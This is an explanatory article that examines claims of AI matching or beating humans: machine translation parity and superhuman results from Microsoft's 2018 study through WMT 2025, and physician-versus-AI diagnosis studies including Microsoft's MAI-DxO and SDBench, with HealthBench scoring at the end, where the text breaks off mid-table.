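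One sentence was originally written in English as "An open, industrial loft in DTLA [downtown Los Angeles] gets a cozy makeover". The Chinese version contained a grammatical error that implied the loft was carrying out the makeover. Microsoft's human translator rendered this as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". The machine translation was "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover", and both professional raters preferred it. A more experienced translator, or one with time to query the source, might have produced a better translation, and the same machine translation would then have looked worse by comparison.

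### A larger test with crowd workers

Graham and colleagues thought the two 2018 re-examinations also had weaknesses. Both used few raters, who often disagreed, and an older ranking method that WMT had abandoned. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk also used only 50 articles in each condition. They had already argued that their effects were large enough to be statistically significant in a modest sample. They were, but *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* points out that significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the real effect.

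Before running their own test, Graham and colleagues calculated that they needed roughly 385 different sentences to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as the one in Microsoft's ratings for text originally written in Chinese. With only 55 texts, the chance would be below 20%.

The researchers used about 900 sentences for each translation, all originally written in Chinese, and showed them in article order. The 131 raters were crowd workers, and the researchers kept only the ratings of those who passed quality checks. The human baseline scored 80.3 and Combo-6 scored 76.5, a significant difference. Crowd workers can therefore detect the human advantage when they have context and rate enough text originally written in Chinese. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

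The same workers also rated whole articles, about 110 for each translation. The human baseline again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0, but this time the difference was not significant, so it would count as parity under Microsoft's definition. Graham and colleagues had expected this result and included the comparison to show how easily a small sample can produce a statistical tie.

They limited their conclusion to the system Microsoft tested in 2018 and did not rule out that other machines had reached human quality. Later parity claims concern stronger systems, some of which score above the human translation for accuracy but below it for fluency, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026).

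## Translation contests since 2019: when systems outrank human translators

In WMT's yearly contest, dozens of systems translate the same texts, and for most language pairs the organisers also commission a human translation. Raters score it along with the systems' output, so it gets its own rank. As in Microsoft's test, a statistical tie with the human translation counts as parity. A system that scores significantly higher is called *superhuman*. Both labels compare a system with one human translation of one set of texts, so a superhuman system isn't necessarily better than the best translators, or even than most.

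In 2019 the WMT contest produced one superhuman result, for Facebook's system from English into German, and two parity results, for English into Russian and German into English. WMT had by then stopped using source texts that were themselves translations, a flaw in Microsoft's 2018 test. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) examined three problems that remained.

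### Toral's retest of the 2019 claims

The 2019 raters saw each article's sentences in order but one at a time, so they could not look back or ahead. The judgments came from crowd workers (about two-thirds) and machine-translation researchers (the rest), not from translators.

The third problem affected only German into English, where raters judged each entry against a human translation called the *reference*. This method can penalise a good translation for using different words from the reference. Facebook's translation scored 35.9 for similarity to the reference on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, while a second human translation, which competed with the systems, scored 21.9. If raters rewarded resemblance to the reference, Facebook's system had an advantage over the competing human translation.

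Toral asked eight translators and six bilingual non-translators to rank translations of the first 20 articles in each language pair, a little over 300 sentences. They compared the translations with the original text, saw the neighbouring sentences and could open the whole article.

| Translation | Raters | Chose human | Chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into German | 2 translators | 36.9% | 34.9% |
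| English into German | 3 non-translators | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| English into Russian | 4 translators | 42.3% | 34.4% |
| English into Russian | 2 non-translators | 45.5% | 35.8% |

Neither German difference was significant, so the superhuman result became parity. Both Russian differences were significant, and the parity claim failed.

For German into English, whether the machine matched human translation depended on which human translation Toral used. Leaving out ties, the two translators who judged the output preferred the competing human translation to the machine's in 60% of their choices, a significant majority. They preferred the human reference translation to the machine's in only 48%, which is parity. They also preferred the competing translation to the reference in 59%, about the same margin as over the machine's.

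The reference translation was closer in wording to the machine's translation than to the other human translation. That could happen if the reference translator had started from machine output, but Toral doesn't suggest this, and keeping close to the German text might have produced the same pattern.

Toral concludes that non-translators are more lenient towards machines, but the evidence is mixed. The only non-translator who judged German into English preferred the machine translation to the human one by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human one. In Russian, however, the non-translators favoured the human translation by a slightly wider margin than the translators did. The extra context may not have mattered much either, since the translators reported rarely or never opening the whole article.

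### Scoring by counting errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark each error, classify it by type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it minor or major. These marks show what a rater disliked, which an overall score doesn't. A formula then turns them into a score.

Suppose a scoring scheme deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, and an article has ten segments (a segment is usually a sentence or a paragraph). The human translation has three slightly awkward phrases, so it loses 3 points, or 0.3 per segment. The machine translation has one awkward phrase and one sentence that reverses the meaning, so it loses 6 points, or 0.6 per segment. A rater who skims both might still prefer the machine translation because it reads more smoothly. The result also depends on the weights, since the translations would tie if the scheme deducted only 2 points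 for a major error.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators apply MQM to leading systems from the 2020 contest in two language pairs, with the full documents in view. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from WMT's crowd-worker ranking, and they clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic scoring programs also outperformed the crowd workers at evaluating translations.

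The professionals didn't always agree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between MQM raters of about 0.58 for English into German and 0.41 for Chinese into English, both higher than with older methods.

### An insurance company's translators

A machine may match professional translators in a narrow field even if it loses to them on news. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) tested this at a multinational insurer, using German documents about business processes and sales training. The human translations came from outside translators the company regularly used. The machine translations came from systems trained partly on insurance texts and given the company's preferred terms.

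Ten of the insurer's in-house translators checked documents in which human and machine segments alternated at random. They corrected mistakes but not style, and flagged three types of error. The researchers told them that everything was machine output, so that they would not spend their time guessing which was which. These are the shares of segments affected, with the human figure first:

| Problem | Into English | Into French | Into Italian |
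|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong terminology | 5.3% / 10.0% | 11.4% / 16.4% | 7.4% / 7.7% |
| Omission | 0.7% / 3.3% | 5.9% / 5.0% | 1.6% / 0.4% |
| Typography | 2.0% / 2.7% | 2.1% / 1.3% | 3.3% / 2.4% |
| Needed any correction | 13.3% / 24.7% | 28.3% / 37.8% | 26.6% / 20.2% |

None of the differences in the three error types was significant. The machine's segments needed correction significantly more often in English and French, but not in Italian, where the human segments needed it slightly more often.

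Fischer and Läubli warn that their samples may have been too small to reveal real differences. The combined results for the three languages support that worry for terminology, with errors in 8.4% of human segments and 11.5% of machine segments (p ≈ 0.07). Omissions, however, appear in almost the same number of segments, 19 human and 18 machine.

The machine had an advantage in company terminology. A rater flagged one human segment for translating *Einzelfirma* (sole proprietorship) differently from the machine segments before it, and the machine's term matched the company's terminology database. The human translators may have had an advantage in style, which the raters were told not to correct. The result is good evidence that a specialised system could match this company's usual translators on omissions and typography, but it doesn't show that the two were equally good overall.

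### Rankings in 2024 and 2025

WMT now uses Error Span Annotation (ESA) for most language pairs. Raters mark minor and major errors without naming their type, then score the segment from 0 to 100. A few pairs still use MQM, where a perfect score is 0 and errors make it negative.

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) shows the human translation in the top group for eight of 11 language pairs, although its opening summary says seven. The top group consists of the winner and any entries that the significance tests can't clearly distinguish from it. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human translation in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had one. A range such as 4–6 in the table means that the tests could not determine the exact rank.

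| Translation | Human rank, 2024 | Human rank, 2025 | Human score, 2025 | Best system's score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English into Icelandic | 1 | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English into Estonian | – | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English into Japanese | 1 | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English into Egyptian Arabic | – | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| Japanese into Chinese (MQM) | 1–3 | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English into Korean (MQM) | – | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
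| English into Maasai | – | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English into Bhojpuri | – | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English into Czech | 1–2 | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech into Ukrainian | 2 | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English into Ukrainian | 4–6 | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English into Serbian | – | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English into Russian | 1 | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech into German | – | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English into Chinese | 2–4 | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 |

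Three other language pairs had human translations in 2024. The Spanish translation ranked first, the Hindi one ranked seventh or eighth out of 11, and both German ones were in the top group.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system in 2025, scored 12.9 points above the human translation in Russian but 9.9 points below it in Icelandic. A general claim that machines translate better than people, or worse, would be wrong for several of the contest's language pairs.

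Gemini's superhuman result in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, means very little. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation scored 9.6, and the organisers describe translation into Maasai as largely unusable.

The ranks also depend on the raters, who differed by language pair. In 2025, the organisers described the raters for six of the 15 pairs as professional translators, or as translators and linguists. The human translation reached the top group in five of those six pairs. The raters for the other nine pairs were bilingual crowd workers with good records, or linguists, researchers and students at a Czech university. The human translation reached the top group in one of those nine.

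If the type of rater made no difference, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The split fits Toral's view that translators judge machine translations more harshly, but the languages and translation agencies differed too. The 2024 results don't show the same pattern. Among the ESA language pairs with a single type of rater, the human translation made the top group in two of the four rated by professionals and three of the four rated by others. Some of the 2025 ranks also depend on very few people. The organisers list only one annotator for Czech into German and another for English into Czech.

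### How the human translations were made

Professional agencies translate the test texts from a written brief. Each language pair may have a different sponsor and agency, which the organisers say may affect quality. They also warn that these translations may not get the checking that a sworn translation or a published novel would. The organisers say raters earn a fair wage for their countries, but they don't say the same of the translators, whose pay may affect how long they spend on a difficult sentence.

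In 2024 the organisers checked the human translations with a program based on GPT-4, which gave its lowest scores to the Russian and Hindi translations. The Russian agency improved its translation after seeing the scores, and it finished first. The Hindi agency insisted that its work was flawless, and the raters placed it below six systems. We can't know where the Russian translation would have finished without the revision, but the human rank in these contests depends partly on whether someone sends the work back. The Ukrainian translation received a better score than the Czech one but finished behind three systems. Either the check missed a problem in it or there was none to find.

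The translators sometimes had better materials than the systems. For spoken Czech in 2025, they watched the videos and corrected the automatic transcripts before translating. The systems received the uncorrected transcripts, although they could also use the videos. The human translation into German still finished behind eight systems.

For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned new instructions encouraging translators to edit machine output, and no human translation for many language pairs. It also planned to have raters compare translations with one another. Machine Translate's guide to the conference, *WMT26*, lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

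When translators edit machine output, a system that outranks them has beaten people with AI help. That should usually be harder than beating people working alone, but not always, because an editor may leave in errors that someone translating from scratch would never have made. In Microsoft's 2018 test, corrected Google output scored far above raw Google output but slightly below a translation from scratch. Modern systems produce much better drafts, so a careful editor might now change very little, and the score would then depend more on the system that produced the draft than on human skill.

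### A better system or a weaker translation

When a system outranks the human translation, the system may be very good or the human translation may be poor. Both probably contributed to the Russian result in 2025. Systems had improved since 2024, when the human translation came first, and the organisers had chosen harder texts. But an automatic check by two language models also gave the Russian human translation the lowest score of the 13 it covered. Both models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, also competed in the contest, so their scores for the human translation deserve some caution.

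A second human translation of the same text helps to separate the two explanations. In 2024, the two human translations from English into German scored −2.0 and −2.5 on MQM, a gap of half a minor error per segment. GPT-4 scored best at −1.6, which was 0.4 ahead of the better human translation and slightly less than the gap between the two human translations.

Whether any system was superhuman also depends on which of the two human translations it is compared with. By the contest's ranking formula, no entry significantly beat the better translation, but two entries significantly beat the weaker one. At most one of those two could have been the better human translation, so at least one was a system.

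The Serbian result in 2025 is stronger evidence of a better system. A translation researcher found problems in the official ratings, including invented words that raters had not marked, and rescored nine translations of 40 documents. The researcher thought the official ratings might have undervalued the human translation, but still placed it clearly below Gemini's and about level with those of two other systems. Of the 15 error-free segment translations, seven were Gemini's and three were human.

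Counting only errors might have been unfair to the human translator, since a translation can be free of errors and still dull. The researcher therefore also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, too small an advantage to offset the difference in errors. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at nearly 6%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes.

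This was one person's judgment of one agency's work, so it doesn't show how Gemini would compare with the best Serbian translators. For every parity claim, Toral asks whether the machine should have to match an average professional or a champion. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Translation has no agreed champion, and WMT compares the machine with whichever translator the agency assigns.

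## Physicians compared with AI on diagnosis

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic AI solved up to 85% of a set of difficult hospital cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The journal *Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The system's score had barely changed, and its advantage shrank mainly because the later comparison was with doctors who could use reference materials.

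### How the benchmark works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), built from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are hard and instructive. In SDBench, a doctor or an AI model starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

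A language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) uses the full case file to answer the requests. It gives a test result only when someone orders that test, and it refuses vague requests. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Doctors and models often ask for findings that the published case doesn't include. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but this hinted that the question was off track, so the researchers had it make up realistic findings instead. In one published transcript, Microsoft's system puts an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease at the top of its list and orders a blood test for it. The Gatekeeper makes up a normal result, and the disorder drops to third place. Because the Gatekeeper has the true diagnosis in its file, invented results like this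 one could steer both the system and the doctors towards the right answer, though the doctors could get this help only from tests they thought to order.

A second model, the Judge (OpenAI's o3), compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct. To score a 4, a diagnosis must name the core disease and omit nothing that would change treatment much. Physicians checked the Judge on 112 diagnoses, half from Microsoft's system and half from doctors, and disagreed with it on five. In four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict, so lenient marking of the AI doesn't explain its lead.

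The pass mark may still be hard on generalists. A diagnosis in the right general category scores only 3 if it makes a major error about the cause or site, or lacks a critical detail. Nori and colleagues point out that when a patient has an undiagnosed cancer, a primary care doctor's job is to form a first hypothesis and refer the patient to an oncologist. A doctor who suspected lymphoma but couldn't name the type might fail the case in SDBench, although in practice that doctor would refer the patient to the right specialist.

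Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model alone settled on antibiotic poisoning and ordered a brain scan, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel, also run on o3, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

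| Doctor or system | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

### Twenty-one generalists

The human baseline came from 21 physicians practising in the United States or Britain, of whom 17 worked in primary care and 4 were hospital generalists. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years.

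The physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, in random order, and completed an average of 36 each. The models' scores in the table cover all 304 cases. This difference didn't give the models an advantage, because they tended to do better on the newest cases. MAI-DxO with o3 and no budget limit scored 83.9% on them.

The researchers set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in all, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right. Nori and colleagues don't state what the physicians earned or whether correct answers paid more. The physicians asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case, which suggests they made some effort rather than just clicking through.

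Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate. But a shortage of tests can't be the main reason physicians scored lower than MAI-DxO, which reached 79.9% accuracy at a lower cost. The most accurate physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o without a panel.

The physicians made one request at a time, while the models could send several questions or tests together. MAI-DxO's accuracy on the 56 cases stayed at 83.9% when the researchers limited it to one request at a time as well.

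Everyday experience may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common disease is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, and that a patient's symptoms fit the rare disease ten times better. In an ordinary clinic, the common disease is still ten times as likely, so a sensible doctor will diagnose it. But a journal looking for instructive cases might be 100 times as likely to publish the rare one, which would make the rare disease ten times as likely among published cases. A model that has read many published case reports may have learned which diseases journals tend to publish.

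SDBench includes some common conditions, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one. A cautious doctor might do much better relative to MAI-DxO if the test included healthy patients.

### Why the physicians could not look anything up

Microsoft told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. King and Nori add that the physicians worked without colleagues or textbooks. Nori and colleagues say they banned searching because the published cases are online, so a search could turn up the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the study might have measured AI instead of the physicians. King and Nori describe the aim as a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

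These are good reasons to forbid an open web search. They don't apply to a printed textbook, which won't contain the answer to a case from 2025, and they hardly apply to a colleague who hasn't read the case. It is also odd to compare doctors' "raw" performance with that of a language model, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of medical writing, more than doctors can memorise, which is why they keep textbooks.

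MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, even though most of the newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended. This suggests that the models didn't get a further advantage from having seen the cases in training.

Critics focused on the physicians' working conditions. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test conditions were artificial and that Microsoft had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and other normal resources. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that all 21 physicians were generalists who could not refer a patient to a specialist. Mind Matters (2025) reported the view of a doctor, Dominic Ng, that Microsoft had rigged the test. Ng complained that the cases were already solved, that no real patients took part, and that the physicians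 could not consult the internet, colleagues or books.

Nori and colleagues disclose these limits and call their measurement of the physicians a "first-order approximation", so "rigged" seems too strong. But the headline comparison of 85% with 20% appeared without that warning, and a reader could easily take 20% for what experienced doctors achieve at work.

### The effect of textbooks and search

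The *Science* version of the study provided data on the critics' main complaint. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, generalists without references diagnosed 22% of the journal cases correctly, and physicians with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%. MAI-DxO scored 83.2%.

References therefore raised the physicians' accuracy by about 14 points and closed a little under a quarter of the 61-point gap. The system's answers did not change, but it went from being 3.7 times as accurate as the physicians to 2.3 times. The 14-point difference accurately measures the effect of references only if the physicians in the two conditions were equally able. It could also be too high, because a physician with internet access might have come across one of the published cases, which was Microsoft's original worry.

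Even the physicians who had references worked alone. Сизов (2026) notes in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle cases like these, but that neither took part. Сизов also reports that the system did best with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Microsoft made a second set of cases from 325 emergency department admissions. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these and generalists scored 46.8%, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The gap was 33 points, compared with 47 on the journal cases when physicians had references. The emergency cases weren't selected for publication in a journal, so they were probably closer to what generalists see at work, which may be why the physicians did better on them.

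### Ten guesses or one

McDuff and colleagues (2025) had tested physicians on the same journal series, with a very different result. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists their study among eight comparisons of physicians with AI. Twenty internal medicine physicians and a version of Google's PaLM 2 worked on 302 cases. The measure was *top-10 accuracy*, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appears in a list of up to ten. The comment gives 44.4% for the physicians and 59.1% for the model.

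The comment labels the 44.4% only "Human" and does not mention whether those physicians could search for information. If they could, physicians working from memory would probably have scored lower, and the model would have led them by more than 15 points. Microsoft's two figures, 22% and 36%, are better evidence of how much references help because the reports state which physicians had them.

The scores of 44% for McDuff's physicians and 20% for Microsoft's don't show that McDuff's were twice as good, because the first counts a correct diagnosis anywhere on a list of ten and the second counts only a single diagnosis. A physician who narrows a case down to five equally likely diseases will always score on a list of ten, but will name the right one first only one time in five. Scoring a list of ten also favors longer lists, because someone who stops after four plausible diseases gives up six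 more guesses that carry no penalty. Fatigue doesn't limit how many diseases a model lists.

The two groups also had different information. In McDuff's study, the physicians and the model received a summary of the whole case, including findings that other doctors had chosen to look for. In SDBench, a physician who doesn't order the decisive test never sees its result. One score can't be converted into the other, because the conversion would depend on how often the physicians listed the right disease without ranking it first, and how often they would have asked for the findings they were given.

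The same answers can produce very different accuracy figures under different scoring rules. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model 143 cases from the same journal. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model listed the right diagnosis first in 52% of them and somewhere in its list in 78.3%. Counting near misses as well raises the figure to 97.9%.

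### Consultations by text chat

Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians and a version of PaLM 2 could question a patient. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios, and 20 primary care physicians and the model interviewed them by text chat. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 66% of the time, and the model's was right 78% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among the physicians' top three 76% of the time and among the model's 90% of the time.

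The *Nature Medicine* comment lists the unfamiliar chat window as a limitation. Physicians normally hear a patient's voice, notice how they walk in and can press on the place that hurts. They can do none of this in a typed conversation, the only kind the model has. Both sides worked under the same conditions, as Google DeepMind's evaluation framework recommends, but those conditions restricted the physicians far more than the model. Letting the physicians see half of the actors in person would show how much of the 12-point gap came from the chat window.

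Saab and colleagues (2026) added some of what was missing by letting 19 primary care physicians and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash look at skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents during the chat. Physicians had the right diagnosis in their top three 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. This gap of 12 points is slightly smaller than Tu's 14 on the same measure, but the model and scenarios were also different, so such a small change is no evidence that the pictures helped the physicians catch up.

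### Second opinions in the emergency room

Brodeur and colleagues also ran an experiment with real patients' records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They asked for a diagnosis at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). At triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, o1 gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis for 67.1% of the patients, compared with 55.3% for the physicians.

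Among the 76 patients, these figures correspond to 51 and 42 correct diagnoses. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference of nine is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Both sides diagnosed the same patients, so a case-by-case comparison could better test whether the difference is due to chance.

The experiment reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) tested second opinions from written records, without scans or other images, so the article's claim that the model outperformed physicians "in emergency room conditions" needs some qualification. An emergency physician can look at the patient and check ten minutes later whether they look worse. The result is still useful because hospitals do ask doctors for opinions on patients they haven't met, but the baseline isn't the performance of the doctors who were treating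 these patients.

Physicians did much better in a simulation by Ferber and colleagues (2026), which used hospital records of emergency patients. Ten physicians from internal medicine, radiology and haemato-oncology (blood diseases and cancer) diagnosed 78.1% of 311 cases correctly, and an AI system built on GPT-4o and o1-preview diagnosed 87.8%. The cases came from a set covering only eight diagnoses, while the cases in SDBench vary greatly. The physicians were accurate even though they requested only 38.3% of the relevant procedures, while the AI system requested 53.5%.

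| Study | Comparison group | Task and scoring | Resources and conditions | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | 21 generalists | 56 journal cases, one diagnosis | No references, colleagues or AI | 19.9% | 83.9% |
| Microsoft in *Science*, 2026 | Generalists | Journal cases, one diagnosis | No references | 22% | 83.2% |
| Microsoft in *Science*, 2026 | Generalists | Journal cases, one diagnosis | Textbooks and search, working alone | 36.1% | 83.2% |
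| Microsoft in *Science*, 2026 | Generalists | 325 emergency admissions, one diagnosis | Questions and tests on request | 46.8% | 80.3% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 internal medicine physicians | 302 journal cases, list of ten | Summary of the whole case; search not specified | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Tu and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 159 scenarios with actors, first choice | Unfamiliar text chat | 66% | 78% |
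| Saab and colleagues | 19 primary care physicians | Scenarios with actors, top three | Text chat with images and documents | 68% | 80% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Physicians giving second opinions | 76 emergency patients at triage, exact or near diagnosis | Written records only | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Ferber and colleagues | 10 physicians from three fields | 311 emergency cases, eight diagnoses | Simulated electronic records | 78.1% | 87.8% |

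The physicians' scores range from 20% to 78%, although every group consisted of qualified doctors. The AI systems scored higher in every row, usually by 10 to 15 points. Microsoft's much larger gaps come from the journal cases and the emergency admissions, where generalists had to find the evidence themselves and give a single answer. Its models were also newer than most of the others, so the conditions the physicians worked under can't fully explain those gaps.

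### What a stronger baseline could change

Specialists are the most obvious addition to the comparison group, but replacing the generalists with them might not raise the score. Suppose, in an invented example, that the cases fall equally into ten fields, and that a specialist solves 70% of cases in their own field and 15% of the rest. On a random mixture of cases, the specialist scores 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 20%, no better than Microsoft's generalists. If a generalist first sends 80% of the patients to the right specialist and the rest to a wrong one, the score rises to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 15%, or 59%. This increase comes from referral, and Microsoft's physicians couldn't refer anyone.

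Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They could begin to answer this with data they already have. Their 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, nearly 14 per case. If each physician had an independent 20% chance of solving any case, at least one member of a group of five would get it right 67% of the time. A real group's success rate would probably be lower, because almost nobody can solve some cases and the group would still have to recognise which suggestion was right. But the researchers could count the cases nobody solved to find the upper limit on what pooling these physicians' answers could achieve.

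A full hospital team with weeks to work would come close to 100% on these cases because, as Ng complained, they were already solved. King and Nori say that reaching the published diagnosis often took several specialists. Such a team would be an unfair baseline for the AI, since cases that doctors never solve have no diagnosis to publish. Still, MAI-DxO's lead over generalists can't be read as a lead over medicine as a whole. It might be more interesting to compare how quickly and cheaply the AI and a team reach the diagnosis.

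More time and some reward for being right would probably help individual physicians too, but neither seems likely to close the 47-point gap that remained after Microsoft gave the physicians textbooks and search. The best physician in the 2025 study scored 41% without references and might have done considerably better with them, but would have had to double that score to match MAI-DxO. The claim that the system beats a generalist working alone on unusual cases therefore seems well supported. The smaller leads in the other studies are less certain, because including an in-person examination or a few specialists could plausibly remove a 12-point lead.

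Giving physicians the AI has not raised their diagnostic scores to the level of the AI alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning on their own and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In McDuff's study, physicians rose from 44.4% to 51.7% with help from the study's model, which scored 59.1% alone. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes the same pattern in complex medical reasoning. On treatment decisions, however, a second trial by Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, close to the 43.7% for GPT-4 alone.

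In the first trial, a physician who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored about 92%. The physicians who used GPT-4 scored 16 points lower because of how they used it. They may have trusted their own first idea or asked it poor questions. Training physicians to use the AI could raise this baseline considerably, but at some point the comparison would be between an AI and a person repeating its answers.

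## Physicians' written answers in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, scores written advice, whereas the diagnosis studies mostly asked physicians to name the right disease. It checks each reply against a list of things physicians thought it should or shouldn't contain. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 13%, while those who could start from newer models' replies scored 48%.

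### From criteria to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician, each ending with a message that needs a reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some are AI-generated and others come from people trying to expose models' weaknesses. The 262 physicians who worked on the benchmark wrote 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 per conversation.

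Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one costs 8. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available.

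Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to rerunning the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. The guide's sample reply is long and meets every positive criterion. The short reply in the table is invented: "Your tablets no longer control your blood sugar, and insulin will. The needles are very fine, and most people soon get used to them."

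| Criterion | Points | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends asking a health professional about the dose | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 22 available | 22 (100%) | 11 (50%) |

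If the short reply had also made up a test result, it would have scored 3 out of 22, or 14%. A single reply can score below zero, but the final average across all conversations has a minimum of zero.

The short reply should lose the 7 points for monitoring, because the patient said she was worried about low blood sugar. Taking off 4 points for not telling her to ask a health professional is harder to justify, because that is sensible advice from a chatbot, but a doctor writing to a patient might not think to give it.

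Agnoli and colleagues compared the AI grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 3,000 grading decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.68 against one another. Poor grading therefore seems unlikely to explain the physicians' 13%. Separately, *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted the criteria without explaining why one point mattered more than another.

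### Improving the models' answers

OpenAI also gave some physicians replies written by its models and asked them to improve on them. Inspect Evals lists these results:

| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 13% |
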